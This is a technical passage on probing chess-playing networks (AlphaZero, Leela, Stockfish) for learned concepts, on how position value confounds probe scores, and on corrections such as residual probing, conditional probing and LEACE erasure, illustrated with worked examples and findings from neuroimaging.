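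McGrath and colleagues observe that king safety, threats and mobility begin to matter for value at about the stage when probes begin to predict many of these concepts well. This may be because AlphaZero learns the concepts and immediately uses them. But a probe that reads only value would also improve at this stage, because that is when value starts to carry information about king safety. A researcher could separate the two explanations by plotting the value-only score beside the probe's score at each stage.

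### Stockfish's network and its handcrafted evaluation

Stockfish versions 12 to 16 contained both a neural network and the handcrafted evaluation, so the two can be compared on the same positions. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) did this with version 14.1 in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. They drew 100,000 random positions from a data set generated by Leela and recorded 13 handcrafted sub-scores, the handcrafted total and the network's evaluation for each, without search.

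They then fitted each evaluation with a weighted sum of the 13 sub-scores. R² was 0.999 for the handcrafted evaluation, which is the sum of these sub-scores, and 0.497 for the network's. So no weighted sum of these concepts explains even half the variance in the network's evaluation.

A probe for the handcrafted total is a probe for value by definition, but the second figure limits how well the network's evaluation can predict that total. The total is one weighted sum of the 13 sub-scores, so it cannot explain more of the network's evaluation than the best weighted sum does. The squared correlation between the total and the evaluation is therefore at most about 0.50, as is the R² of a straight line predicting the total from the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues' probe for the total exceeded 0.75 in AlphaZero. The networks and positions differ, so this does not show that their probe used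 more than AlphaZero's value. The 0.50 limit does show that two estimates of value can differ substantially, so it is worth calculating how well the network's evaluation predicts the target even when the target is itself an estimate of value.

Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values to divide the credit among concepts. A concept's Shapley value is the average increase in R² when it joins the formula, taken over all the orders in which the concepts could join, so it depends on which other concepts are in the formula. Suppose material alone explains 0.5 of the variance, mobility alone 0.3, and both together 0.6. Material adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4, while mobility's is 0.2. The squared correlations, which determine the value-only scores for a straight-line fit, are still 0.5 and 0.3.

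Each concept's share does limit its squared correlation with the evaluation, though. With 13 concepts, each one comes first in a thirteenth of the orders, where its gain in R² equals its squared correlation. In the other orders its gain cannot be negative, because least squares never fits worse with an extra concept. The squared correlation is therefore at most 13 times the share. The last column below applies this limit to the published figures for the network.

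| Sub-score | Share in the network's evaluation | Share in the handcrafted evaluation | Highest possible squared correlation with the network's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | No limit |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | No limit |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.72 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 0.52 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.30 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.25 |
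| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

Shapley values for R² should add up to the R² of the full formula. The handcrafted column adds up to 1.000 once the five sub-scores for individual piece types, which the table leaves out, are included. The network's adds up to 0.749 instead of 0.497, and the paper does not explain the difference, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact sizes. If both columns are rescaled to add up to 1, material has nearly the same share in each (0.55 and 0.57), while king safety has 0.03 in the network and 0.09 in the handcrafted evaluation.

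Material clearly has the most potential for a value confound. Its share of 0.412 doesn't guarantee that its squared correlation with value is that high, but the squared correlation is more likely to be above the share than below it, because a concept usually adds less when it overlaps with others. The confound is probably much smaller for Stockfish's king-safety term, and a linear function of value could explain almost none of the variation in threats and space.

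These limits may not hold for another network. In AlphaZero, threats contribute noticeably to value, and McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games, where captures are often pending. A threat that is about to win a piece matters more in such positions than in quieter ones.

Pálsson and Björnsson also probed the network, at its input and after its first hidden layer, using a linear probe with a penalty on the squared weights. They stopped there because the network then splits into eight branches, one for each range of piece counts. R² was higher after the first layer than at the input for every concept. Material scored highest, while threats and king safety scored lowest. R² more than quadrupled for "winnable", which scales the evaluation down in endgames that are hard to win, but barely rose for space.

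They take the gains as a sign that the network is learning to represent these concepts. Confounding with value would produce much the same pattern, because the concepts with large shares in the evaluation did well and those with tiny shares did badly or gained little. "Winnable" is an especially doubtful case because it is an adjustment to the score and so depends on it. The study already had the network's evaluation for all 100,000 positions, so calculating value-only scores would have taken one extra fit per concept.

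A concept's importance for playing strength cannot replace a measure of how closely the concept tracks value. In a 2024 study, Pálsson and Björnsson retrained the network of Stockfish 15.1 six times, each time leaving out all positions with one concept, and had each version play 9,000 games against a normally trained one. Leaving out positions where only one side has the bishop pair lowered the engine's rating by 21.7 Elo points, and doing the same for the knight pair lowered it by 10.0, yet probes predicted the two concepts almost equally well. Across the six concepts, linear probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the rating loss, but with only six data points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96.

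### When the formula is a poor version of the concept

Although its share is small, king safety is something Pálsson and Björnsson conclude the network evaluates in a different and better way than the handcrafted formula. They examined positions where the formula and the network gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The formula often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, while the network's assessment of the attack was more realistic.

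A low value-only score for king safety may mean that danger to the king has little to do with who wins in those positions, or that the formula measures that danger badly. A low probe score is ambiguous too. McGrath and colleagues got relatively low probe scores for Stockfish's evaluation of threats, but high ones for whether a player can capture the queen and whether there is a threat of mate. They suggest that AlphaZero may compute the threats but weigh them differently from Stockfish, or that the information is too spread out for a sparse probe.

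Improving the king-safety formula does not remove the confound. The more accurately the score measures the danger of being mated, the better it predicts the result, and the higher its value-only score becomes. An easier approach is to break the formula into facts about the board, such as how many enemy pieces attack the squares next to the king or how many pawns stand in front of it. These depend less on a programmer's judgement, and a researcher can calculate a value-only score for each one.

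There seem to be no published figures for current networks like those for Stockfish 14.1. Stockfish 18, the newest version according to *PAWN* (2026), no longer has a handcrafted evaluation to compare with its network. Work on Leela still takes its concepts from Stockfish 8. Sandmann and colleagues use them to measure how the moves favoured at each layer would change king safety or material, which is a measure of move choice rather than of correlation with Leela's value head. Anyone who probes these networks has to run an older Stockfish for the concept labels and calculate the value-only scores on their own positions.

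## Regressing value out of the probe

Subtracting position value's score on a concept from a probe's score can mislead, because the layer and value may predict different parts of the concept. For example, an early block might encode a lot about threats but almost nothing about who is winning. If its probe scores 0.40 and value alone scores 0.49, the difference is −0.09, even though the block encodes information about threats that value lacks.

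A researcher can instead remove position value from the concept, give it to the probe as an extra input, or erase it from the activations. These corrections test different things, and the same layer can score 0 under one and 1 under another.

### Taking value out of the concept

Residual probing changes the labels and leaves the activations as they are. The researcher reuses the function f behind the value-only score, such as the concept's averages within groups of similar v, and subtracts its prediction from each label c to get the residual concept

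r = c − f(v)

with the same f for training, validation and test positions. Finally, the researcher fits a new probe that predicts r from the activations and computes R² against the variance of r.

In the earlier example, where material has a standard deviation of 2 pawns and a correlation of 0.7 with v, the best line predicts an advantage of 1.4 pawns at v = 0.5. At that value, a player who is 3 pawns ahead has a residual of +1.6, and one who is 1 pawn ahead has −0.4. For a yes/no concept, f(v) is the share of positions near v that have the property. If that share is 80%, a position with the property has a residual of 0.2 and one without it has −0.8. These residuals are no longer yes/no labels, so the probe has to be a linear regression scored by R².

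In the example, the residual has a standard deviation of 1.43 pawns, so a fixed sparsity penalty λ shrinks the weights 1.4 times as strongly, relative to the label, as it did for the original concept. Rescaling the residual to the original concept's standard deviation, or choosing λ again on the validation positions, corrects this.

The score measures how well a linear probe predicts whether a position has more or less of the concept than expected from its value. If f captures the whole relationship between c and v, a layer that encodes only v scores zero. But a layer can encode the concept perfectly and still score low. If c and v have unit variance and a correlation of 0.7, the residual is c − 0.7v. A probe on a layer that encodes only c has no v to subtract, so its R² is 0.51. This problem is most likely in early blocks, which may compute a concept before the network has an estimate of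 the result.

### Giving value to the probe

Conditional probing avoids that problem by giving the probe the position's value as an input. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed the method for language models, where the usual baseline is the identity of the word. They imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself does not determine it. Ambiguous words are rare, so a probe on this representation does worse than a probe on the word alone. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's therefore gives a negative result, even though the representation carries information that the word lacks.

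Their procedure needs two probes. One takes the baseline alone, and the other takes the baseline and the activations joined into a single list of inputs. The difference between their scores is what the activations add. For chess the baseline is v, or better f(v). If the scores are R², the two are linked by

joint R² = R² from value + (1 − R² from value) × partial R²

where the joint R² belongs to the probe with both inputs, and the partial R² is the share of the variance left over by value that the activations explain. With 0.49 from value alone and 0.60 from value plus activations, the activations explain 0.11 of the remaining 0.51, which is about 22%. In pawns, material has a variance of 4, value alone leaves a mean squared error of 2.04, and adding the activations brings it down to 1.60.

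For a yes/no concept, Hewitt and colleagues' measure works better than accuracy. They score each probe by its average log loss, which measures in bits how uncertain the label remains. A balanced label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If a probe on value alone leaves 0.80 bits and a probe on value plus activations leaves 0.60, the activations contribute 0.20 bits, a quarter of the uncertainty that remained after value.

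If the probe is sparse, the sparsity penalty should apply to the weights on the activations but not to the weight on value. Otherwise the fit may shrink the weight on value, and the joint probe can score lower than a probe on value alone.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, object to adding a confound to the inputs, because a model's overall fit can only rise when it gains a useful predictor. The objection holds for the joint score by itself, but conditional probing meets it by subtracting the score of a probe given only value.

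Apart from sampling error and penalties, the partial R² is never lower than the residual-probing score. Both are fractions of the variance in c that value leaves unexplained, but the joint probe has value as an additional input. The two scores are equal when a linear probe can read value from the layer, which is roughly true near the value head. The layer that encodes only c scores 0.51 under residual probing and 1 under conditional probing.

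Conditioning can change how a concept appears to develop with depth. When Hewitt and colleagues subtracted the baseline score from the probe's score on the language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word embedding decayed, while the rest persisted into deeper layers. In ELMo, an older model, the baseline-subtracted score fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the two upper layers, while the conditional score fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment. The fall in AlphaZero's threat scores after the early blocks would be worth checking in the same way.

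Conditional probing controls only for the value measure the researcher supplies. Suppose a middle block encodes its own estimate of the result, u, which has a correlation of 0.7 with the concept, and the supplied measure, v, is a noisy copy of u that shares 80% of its variance. A probe on v alone then has an R² of 0.39, and a joint probe on v and the activations has an R² of 0.49. The activations appear to explain 16% of the variance that v leaves unexplained, although the block encodes only an estimate of who is winning. Including a deep search score alongside v reduces this error.

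### Erasing value from the activations

The remaining approach is to edit the activations so that no linear probe can recover value, then fit an ordinary probe for the unchanged concept. This tests whether the concept can still be decoded after linearly decodable information about value is removed.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced an early method of this kind, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), for discrete attributes such as gender. INLP trains a linear classifier for the attribute, then removes the component along the classifier's weights from every activation vector. Other directions usually still partly predict the attribute, so the method trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats.

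INLP can destroy the signal for a concept along with value, even when the two are independent. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ = v + n and a₂ = n, where v is value, n is independent of v, and both have variance 1. The best linear probe for v is a₁ − a₂. Deleting that direction leaves a₁ + a₂ = v + 2n, from which a new probe still predicts v with an R² of 0.2. A second round deletes that direction too, which removes the last of both v and n. If n was the signal for the concept, no probe can recover it from this layer.

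*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives an exact solution. It proves that a linear model cannot predict a label better than a constant if and only if every activation has zero covariance with the label. For class labels, this result holds for every convex loss, and zero covariance means that the classes have the same average activations. For a continuous quantity such as v, the result holds only for squared error, which is enough here because R² is based on squared error.

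Among all linear edits (with a constant shift) that reach zero covariance, LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least on average. The general formula rescales the activations to equal variance in every direction, projects out the part that covaries with the label, and undoes the rescaling. With a single quantity v it reduces to

x′ = x − Cov(x, v̂) / Var(v̂) × (v̂ − mean of v̂)

where x is the activation vector and v̂ is the best linear prediction of v from x. In other words, the researcher regresses each activation on the layer's own linear estimate of value and keeps what is left over. In the two-activation example, v̂ = a₁ − a₂, and the edit turns both activations into n. Value is gone and n is intact.

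In practice, the methods differ greatly in how much they disturb unrelated information. *LEACE* compared them by erasing 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, a language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) also found that one well-chosen projection hides gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes the rest of the space less.

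If a linear probe could read v exactly before erasure, the highest possible R² afterwards is 1 minus the value-only score. In the running example, that maximum is 0.51. The erased layer scores 0.11, which is 22% of the maximum, the same percentage as before. A paper that reports only "0.60 before erasure, 0.11 after" makes the loss look worse than it is.

Erasure can also remove the concept itself. In a layer that encodes only c, the best linear prediction of v is a multiple of c, so LEACE deletes c and the score falls to zero. Regressing the activations on the recorded v instead of v̂ avoids this, because it leaves c − 0.7v, which still predicts c with an R² of 0.51.

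SPLINCE, a newer method analysed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), removes all linear information about one attribute while preserving the activations' covariance with a task label. This may help in behavioural tests, where the network continues computing with the edited activations. It makes no difference to an unpenalised linear probe, which gets the same information from any edit that removes the same single direction.

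### What a straight-line correction leaves behind

All three corrections fail if the relationship between value and the concept is curved and the correction is linear. In the earlier example with material differences of up to 14 pawns, a linear fit in v missed 9% of the variance in material difference, and a probe could recover all of that 9% from the value head's output before the squashing step. Conditional probing with v as a plain extra input would therefore give a partial R² of 1 to a layer that holds only this output, even though the layer encodes only value on a different scale.

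For residual and conditional probing, the remedy is to use the fitted curve f(v), the average of c at each level of v. Subtracting it from c leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every function of v. The groups of v used for averaging need to be narrow at the extremes, where v barely changes as the material advantage grows. Adding the unsquashed value output as an input to the baseline accounts for variation within those outer groups.

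To erase value, the researcher can treat the 50 value groups as classes and apply LEACE. This removes at most 49 of AlphaZero's 16,384 dimensions per block and gives every group the same average activations, so a linear probe can no longer benefit from differences between the groups. The researcher should then fit a fresh linear regression for v and for each group label to confirm that R² is about zero. A ranking measure can give a different answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score may still rank members of two groups better than chance when the group averages are equal.

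A nonlinear probe could still recover value from the edited activations, for instance if their spread depends on v. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses such cases by projecting along the gradients of a neural-network classifier instead of a linear one. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless the process that generated them is known in detail. Conditional probing, in which the value-only probe can be as flexible as the joint one, is therefore a better choice when the concept probe is nonlinear.

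### What brain decoding found

Neuroscientists train "decoders" that predict from a brain scan what a person was seeing or doing. They face the same ambiguity about what information a decoder uses, and they have tested corrections for confounds on real and simulated data.

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that common decoding methods can pick up confounds that classical analysis eliminates. In their case study, the decoder predicted which of two rules a participant was applying, but reaction times correlated with the rule. When they regressed out reaction time, above-chance decoding disappeared in many brain locations. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, attributed this sensitivity to summary statistics that ignore the direction of an effect. If slow responses raise a signal in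 one participant and lower it in another, the effects tend to cancel in a classical average, but both push decoding accuracy above chance. R² also ignores direction, so value raises a probe's R² whether the concept helps or hurts the player to move.

In a passage quoted in Discover's *fMRI more voxels more problems*, Todd and colleagues object to the claim "Brain region A represents information X" but not to saying that a region can predict a behaviour. They are distinguishing between information that a region represents and information that can be decoded from it.

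Later results varied. Snoek and colleagues cite a study of Huntington's disease in which correcting for scanner site lowered accuracy substantially, but only when site and disease were correlated. They also cite a study in which a correction changed little. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* (2019) notes that some researchers found no effect of reaction time on task decoding, but regresses out reaction time as a precaution.

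Snoek and colleagues then tested the corrections by predicting the gender of 217 people from two types of brain scan, with brain size as the confound. Brain size alone gave a classification score of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. Regressing brain size out of every measurement, using all participants at once, lowered performance to significantly below chance in every analysis of one scan type and some analyses of the other.

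A decoder that does worse than guessing indicates an error in the procedure. Regression over the full data set makes each measurement's correlation with brain size exactly zero across all participants. If gender and brain size were the same variable, a negative relation among the test participants would have to offset any chance positive relation among the training participants. The decoder would learn the positive relation and fail on the test participants. In simulations, the bias grew with the number of measurements and with the correlation between confound and target.

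The bias disappeared when Snoek and colleagues fitted the regression on the training participants in each cross-validation fold and applied those coefficients to the test participants. Others have adopted the procedure. *Family lexicon* uses it to remove the effect of name length from brain responses to familiar people and places, and *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* uses it to remove eight confounds at once.

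As an alternative, Snoek and colleagues tried discarding participants until brain size and gender were no longer significantly correlated. This removed 46% of the sample for one scan type and 40% for the other, yet performance often rose. The discarded participants tended to be harder for the decoder to classify. To illustrate this, they picked the one of 1,000 simulated data sets in which discarding samples helped most. Accuracy there rose from 0.59 to 0.80, and the decoder had misclassified 75% of the discarded samples but only 20% of the rest. This was an extreme case, but the real scans showed the same pattern. A chess researcher who drops positions until concept and value are uncorrelated could inflate the probe's score in the same way.

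Subtracting f(v) from the concept requires fitting only two coefficients or about fifty averages, so with 100,000 positions the choice of fitting positions makes hardly any difference. But correcting the activations requires a separate slope for each of the 16,384 activations in an AlphaZero block, or 49,152 in a Leela layer, so those slopes, and the covariances that LEACE uses, should be estimated from the training positions only.

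### When value depends on the concept

Brain size and reaction time are nuisance variables, but the network may compute value from the concept being tested. If it does, correcting for value also removes some of the concept. Suppose a half-trained network evaluates positions almost entirely by counting material, so that v and material have a correlation of 0.95. Less than 10% of the variance in material remains after the subtraction, and a layer that encodes only the exact material count scores about 0.10 on the residual. If v were exactly proportional to material, the residual would be zero. A low corrected score for a concept that closely tracks value is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

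The correction can also create a score for a concept that the layer does not contain. Let material M and king safety K be independent, each with variance 1, and let v = M + K. The best prediction of K from v is v/2, so the residual of K is

K − (M + K)/2 = (K − M)/2

The residual of M is (M − K)/2, which is the residual of K with the opposite sign. M and K are unrelated across all positions, but among positions with equal value, a player with more material must have a less safe king. After the subtraction, a probe can therefore predict king safety by counting pieces.

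The following scores are for K, which value alone predicts with an R² of 0.5.

| What the layer holds | Ordinary probe | Residual probing | Conditional probing (partial R²) | Probe after LEACE erases v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| M only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| v and M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose a position's value v is the sum of king safety K and another term M. A layer that holds only M contains no information about king safety, yet it gets the same corrected scores as a layer that holds only K. Conditional probing gives it a perfect score because the probe also receives v and can compute K as v − M. Only the ordinary probe scores the two layers differently, so corrected scores should always be reported with the uncorrected ones.

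Task-conditional erasure also separates them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts erasure across the whole data set with this version, which imposes the constraint within each level of the task label. With K as the task, the edit removes only activations that vary with value among positions of equal king safety. A layer that holds only K has no such variation and keeps its score of 1, while layers that hold only v or only M drop to 0. Because the edit uses the concept labels, the researcher has to fit it on the training positions. A layer with v and M still scores 1 after the edit.

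That last layer passes every test for K, but it is harder to say whether it represents K. A later block can obtain K from it with one subtraction, and v and M together carry the same linear information as K and M. McGrath and colleagues assume that a layer represents a concept if it linearly predicts it, and by that standard the layer represents K. But it also represents K − M, 2K + M and every other linear mixture of the two, so we learn little about king safety in particular. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, in *Decoding the Brain*, call the step from decodable information to strong evidence of representation the "Decoder's Dictum" and argue that it is false. The table supports them at least to the extent that K is decodable from the layer even though nothing in the layer need vary with king safety alone. Whether the network treats v − M as king safety depends on what later blocks do with it,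 and finding that out requires an intervention.

Real evaluations combine more than two concepts, which weakens the artefact. If v is the sum of n independent concepts with equal variance, a layer that holds v and M has a partial R² of 1/(n − 1)² for each of the other concepts, which is 0.25 when n is three and 0.04 when n is six. The artefact will be larger for a concept that accounts for most of the variance left in the evaluation after material.

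A researcher can test for it by adding material to the baseline. With three ingredients, v and M together predict K with an R² of 0.5. A layer that holds only v and M adds nothing to that baseline, while a layer that also holds K explains the remaining half of the variance in K.

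## Comparing with the input, untrained networks, and other layers and checkpoints

The main probing studies of AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish did not correct their scores for position value. Instead, they compared each score with that of a probe trained on the raw board, on a network with random weights, on random labels, or on another block or stage of training. Each comparison takes little work and rules out a real alternative explanation. But none of them holds position value constant, so a probe that detects only value can pass all four.

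### Probing the raw board

A network adds no new information about a position, but it can make information easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to use. Training a weak probe on the raw input shows how much it can extract before the network processes the position. If a probe on a later block does better, the network has made the information easier to extract.

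Each side's material was predictable from AlphaZero's input, while the difference between the two sides became predictable only after training. But the material difference is also a weighted sum of the input, with +9 for every square that holds the player's own queen, −9 for every square that holds the opponent's, and so on. A linear probe without a penalty could therefore predict it from the raw board with an R² of 1, so the contrast doesn't by itself show that AlphaZero learns to compute the difference.

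The sparsity penalty probably explains why the probe failed. To count one side's material exactly, a probe needs a weight of 1 for pawns on 48 squares and weights of 3, 3, 5 and 9 for the other pieces on 64 squares each. These weights total 1,328, so at the smallest penalty the team tried, λ = 0.003, they add about 4 to the loss. If one side's material has a standard deviation of 10 points, always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 100, so the exact probe has a much lower loss. For the difference in material between the two sides, the weights total 2,656 and add about 8 to the loss. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, always predicting the average gives an error of only 4, about half the loss of the exact probe, so the fit produces a much cruder probe.

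This calculation assumes that the team did not rescale the labels or the inputs. It agrees with McGrath and colleagues' comment that their sparsity level limits the probe to part of the input. If a trained block represents the difference in one activation, the probe needs only a single weight, which adds almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. The comparison with the input therefore shows only that the later blocks contain a compact signal that varies with material. As noted earlier, that signal could be an estimate of position value.

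The penalty can also distort comparisons between blocks and checkpoints. If training doubles the size of a block's activations and changes nothing else, the probe needs weights only half as large. This halves the penalty, so the probe's score can rise even though the block contains no new information. Researchers can prevent this by rescaling every activation to unit variance before fitting.

### Why random weights give good scores

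An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat than the raw board, because even random weights turn the input into many new nonlinear features. These features can help a linear probe detect the bishop pair, for example. Let a be 1 if the player has a light-squared bishop and b be 1 if the player has a dark-squared one. The label is 1 only when both are 1, so it equals ab. If each bishop is present in half the positions, independently of the other, the best weighted sum of a and b reaches an R² of only 0.67.

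Now add one unit with arbitrary weights:

f = max(0, 0.8a + 0.5b − 0.6)

Its output is 0.7 when both bishops are present, 0.2 when only the light-squared one is, and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum 2f − 0.4a equals ab in all four cases, so a linear probe that can also use f reaches an R² of 1, even though the unit is untrained. Most other weights would also work, provided the unit is active in some of the four cases and inactive in others. Real random units mix many squares, and none isolates the two bishops so neatly, but each AlphaZero block has 16,384 units and the probe can combine them.

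Skip connections, which add each block's input to its output, also carry information about the board forward, even when the weights are random. The two convolutions in each block combine every square with its neighbours, which extends an activation's reach by two squares. By the third or fourth block, an activation can depend on the whole board. Scores for long-range concepts can therefore rise over the first few blocks of an untrained network.

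Hammersborg and Strümke trained one chess network on a 6×6 board and another on a 4×5 board, and built balanced sets of 500,000 positions for each concept. In the 6×6 network, probes could detect a material advantage and a mating threat at the start of training. The 4×5 network has half as many filters per layer and no skip connections, and its probe for material improved only as training went on. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute the early scores to the larger network's size and its skip connections. Without the first checkpoint, a reader could have taken the 6×6 network's later material scores as evidence of learning.

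### An untrained network has not learned value

If a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, training added something the probe can use. But the untrained network lacks everything learned in training, including an estimate of who is winning, because its value head returns an arbitrary function of the position. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a network that learned king safety from one that learned only to predict the result.

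Suppose a king-safety probe reaches an R² of 0.40 on an untrained block and 0.61 on the same block after training. If the trained block carries the same general features as before plus the network's value estimate v, and v explains 35% of the king-safety variance those features leave unexplained, the new score is 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.61. The trained network then beats the random baseline by 0.21 entirely because it encodes value.

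An untrained network's activations can still predict an engine's evaluation to some extent, because they encode the piece locations and material is a large part of any evaluation. But they lack a trained network's compact estimate of the position's value, which creates the value confound.

Conditional probing can combine the two controls. The baseline probe gets the position's value and the untrained block's activations, and the second probe gets the trained activations as well. In the example, the baseline would score 0.61. If the second probe scored 0.75, the trained activations would explain 36% of what the baseline left unexplained. Because the second probe takes two sets of 16,384 activations, it needs more than the 100,000 training positions used in the AlphaZero study.

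Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether an untrained baseline makes probe scores more informative. They used the Stockfish 15.1 network and six concepts whose importance they had measured by how many Elo points the engine lost when it trained without each one. Using a million positions, they probed the second layer of the trained network and of a network with random weights with a linear probe, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. They then correlated three versions of the probe score with the Elo loss.

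| Probe | Accuracy on the trained network | Minus accuracy on the untrained network | Minus accuracy on a network trained without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Subtracting the untrained score slightly lowered the correlation for every probe, and they conclude that this baseline "did not prove helpful" in their domain. With only six concepts, differences of 0.01 to 0.05 are well within what chance could produce. The test also measures how much a concept matters for playing strength, and a baseline could fail this test and still correctly show that random features account for most of a probe's score.

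The last column comes from networks retrained without the positions where the concept is present, such as those where only one side has a queen. Unlike a network with random weights, a retrained network still learns to evaluate positions from the remaining data, which was more than 86% of the original set for every concept. Probe accuracy fell noticeably in the retrained networks for the queen advantage and the bishop pair and stayed about the same for the other four concepts.

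Even this baseline does not hold value constant. The network trained without queen-advantage positions assigned the queen a value about half a pawn lower than the other networks did, so its evaluations are probably off in the positions the probe has to recognise. The fall in accuracy could therefore come from a worse value estimate or from a missing representation of the queen advantage. The method also requires a full training run per concept, which is practical for Stockfish's small network but much less so for Leela.

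### Random weights and look-ahead in Leela

For some probes, an untrained network is a better control than it is for material or king safety. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* describes such a probe, which predicts the player's second move in a chess puzzle (the third move of the line, counting the opponent's reply). It starts from the square where the first move lands and compares activations on pairs of squares to find where the third move will land. It then finds the square the piece will come from. The probe was right on 92% of about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of Leela does not.

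Position value can explain little of this probe's accuracy, because a single number cannot pick out one of 64 squares. The more serious alternative is that the probe infers the square from the board itself, for instance because the attacking pieces all point at one square next to the enemy king. Random weights preserve that information, so a probe on an untrained Leela measures how well the square can be predicted from the board alone.

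Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment layer by layer on trained and randomly initialised networks. They used puzzles that Leela solves and "forgotten" puzzles, where an intermediate layer favours the right move but the final output does not. On the trained network, accuracy reached 90% for solved puzzles and 79% for forgotten ones. The random network also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so at least part of this gap may arise because their third move is harder to guess from the board. This makes the gap weaker evidence that Leela looks ahead less well in forgotten puzzles.

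A probe could still do better on the trained network than on the random one even if the trained network doesn't represent a planned move. Training might create features that mark weakly defended squares, which would help predict where the third move lands. Both teams therefore also changed activations inside Leela and measured the effect on its choice of move.

### Random labels

Random labels show whether a probe is memorising, but a probe that reads only position value also passes this control. A score of zero is stronger evidence for some types of label than for others.

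For continuous labels, such as the normally distributed ones that McGrath and colleagues used, a score of zero is informative. Without a penalty, a linear probe with 16,384 weights trained on 100,000 positions would fit some of the noise, and its expected R² on the test positions would be about −16,384 / 83,615, or −0.20. The zero in the AlphaZero study shows that the sparsity penalty prevented this overfitting.

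A score of zero on random yes/no labels shows very little, because guesses about coin flips are right half the time however badly the probe has overfitted. Hammersborg and Strümke ran this kind of control on Leela. It could have failed only through an error, such as the same position appearing in both the training and held-out sets.

The control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed for language models in 2019 are more demanding. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Words recur in the test data, so a probe that can memorise the labels does well on the control, and the gap between its real and control scores shrinks. Chess positions seldom recur, and studies remove the duplicates, so memorising a random label for each position would not help a probe on the test set.

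A closer equivalent would give a random label to each placement of the two kings. There are about 3,600 legal placements, so most of those in the test set would also occur in training. A good score would show that the probe and the block together can build arbitrary functions of the board, and a high score for a real concept would then mean less. (The AlphaZero study of Hex used scrambled boards as its control.)

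To make the control sensitive to the value confound, the researcher sorts the positions by v into 50 groups, as for the value-only score, and shuffles the concept's labels within each group. The shuffled labels keep the concept's relationship with value but lose every other connection to the board. The probe's score on them shows how high it can score using value alone in that block and with that penalty.

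If material has a correlation of 0.7 with v, a layer that holds v exactly scores about 0.49 on both the real and the shuffled labels, so the difference is zero. A layer that holds only material scores 1 on the real labels and about 0.24 on the shuffled ones, because material predicts value and value predicts the shuffled labels. A layer that contains neither value nor anything related to it scores about zero on the shuffled labels, which is a reason to run this control on each block separately.

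### Comparing blocks and checkpoints

McGrath and colleagues plotted each concept's scores on a grid, with depth on one axis and training time on the other, and called these "what-when-where plots". Only the activations differ between points on the grid, so any variation in the scores must come from the activations' content or scale.

A grid of scores supports relative claims better than a single score does. An R² of 0.6 is hard to interpret alone, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 between two blocks shows that the blocks in between made something easier to extract. The team write that no threshold between 0 and 1 determines whether a concept is present, and that sharp jumps seem to be stronger evidence that the network computes it.

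The comparisons exclude different explanations, and most of them leave value as a possibility:

| Comparison | Explanation excluded if the trained block scores clearly higher | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board | The probe only adds up piece locations | Random nonlinear features, value |
| Untrained network | The architecture and random features are enough | Value or anything else that training adds |
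| Random labels | The probe overfits | Value, game phase, any other real signal |
| Labels shuffled within value groups | Value alone is enough | Confounders other than value |
| Earlier blocks | The concept was equally easy to extract earlier in the network | A value estimate that improves with depth |
| Earlier checkpoints | The network had the information before that stage of training | A value estimate that improves with training |
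| Network trained without the concept | Training on other positions gives the same score | A changed value estimate in those positions |

Repeating the analysis on another network guards against a different error, a result that depends on one set of initial weights. McGrath and colleagues did this with a second AlphaZero training run and found very similar grids. Hammersborg and Strümke's Leela replication serves the same purpose. It sampled 12 stages of training, more densely at the start. Both repetitions make the curves credible as measurements, but all of these networks learn to predict the game's outcome, so a value confound would appear in each in much the same way.

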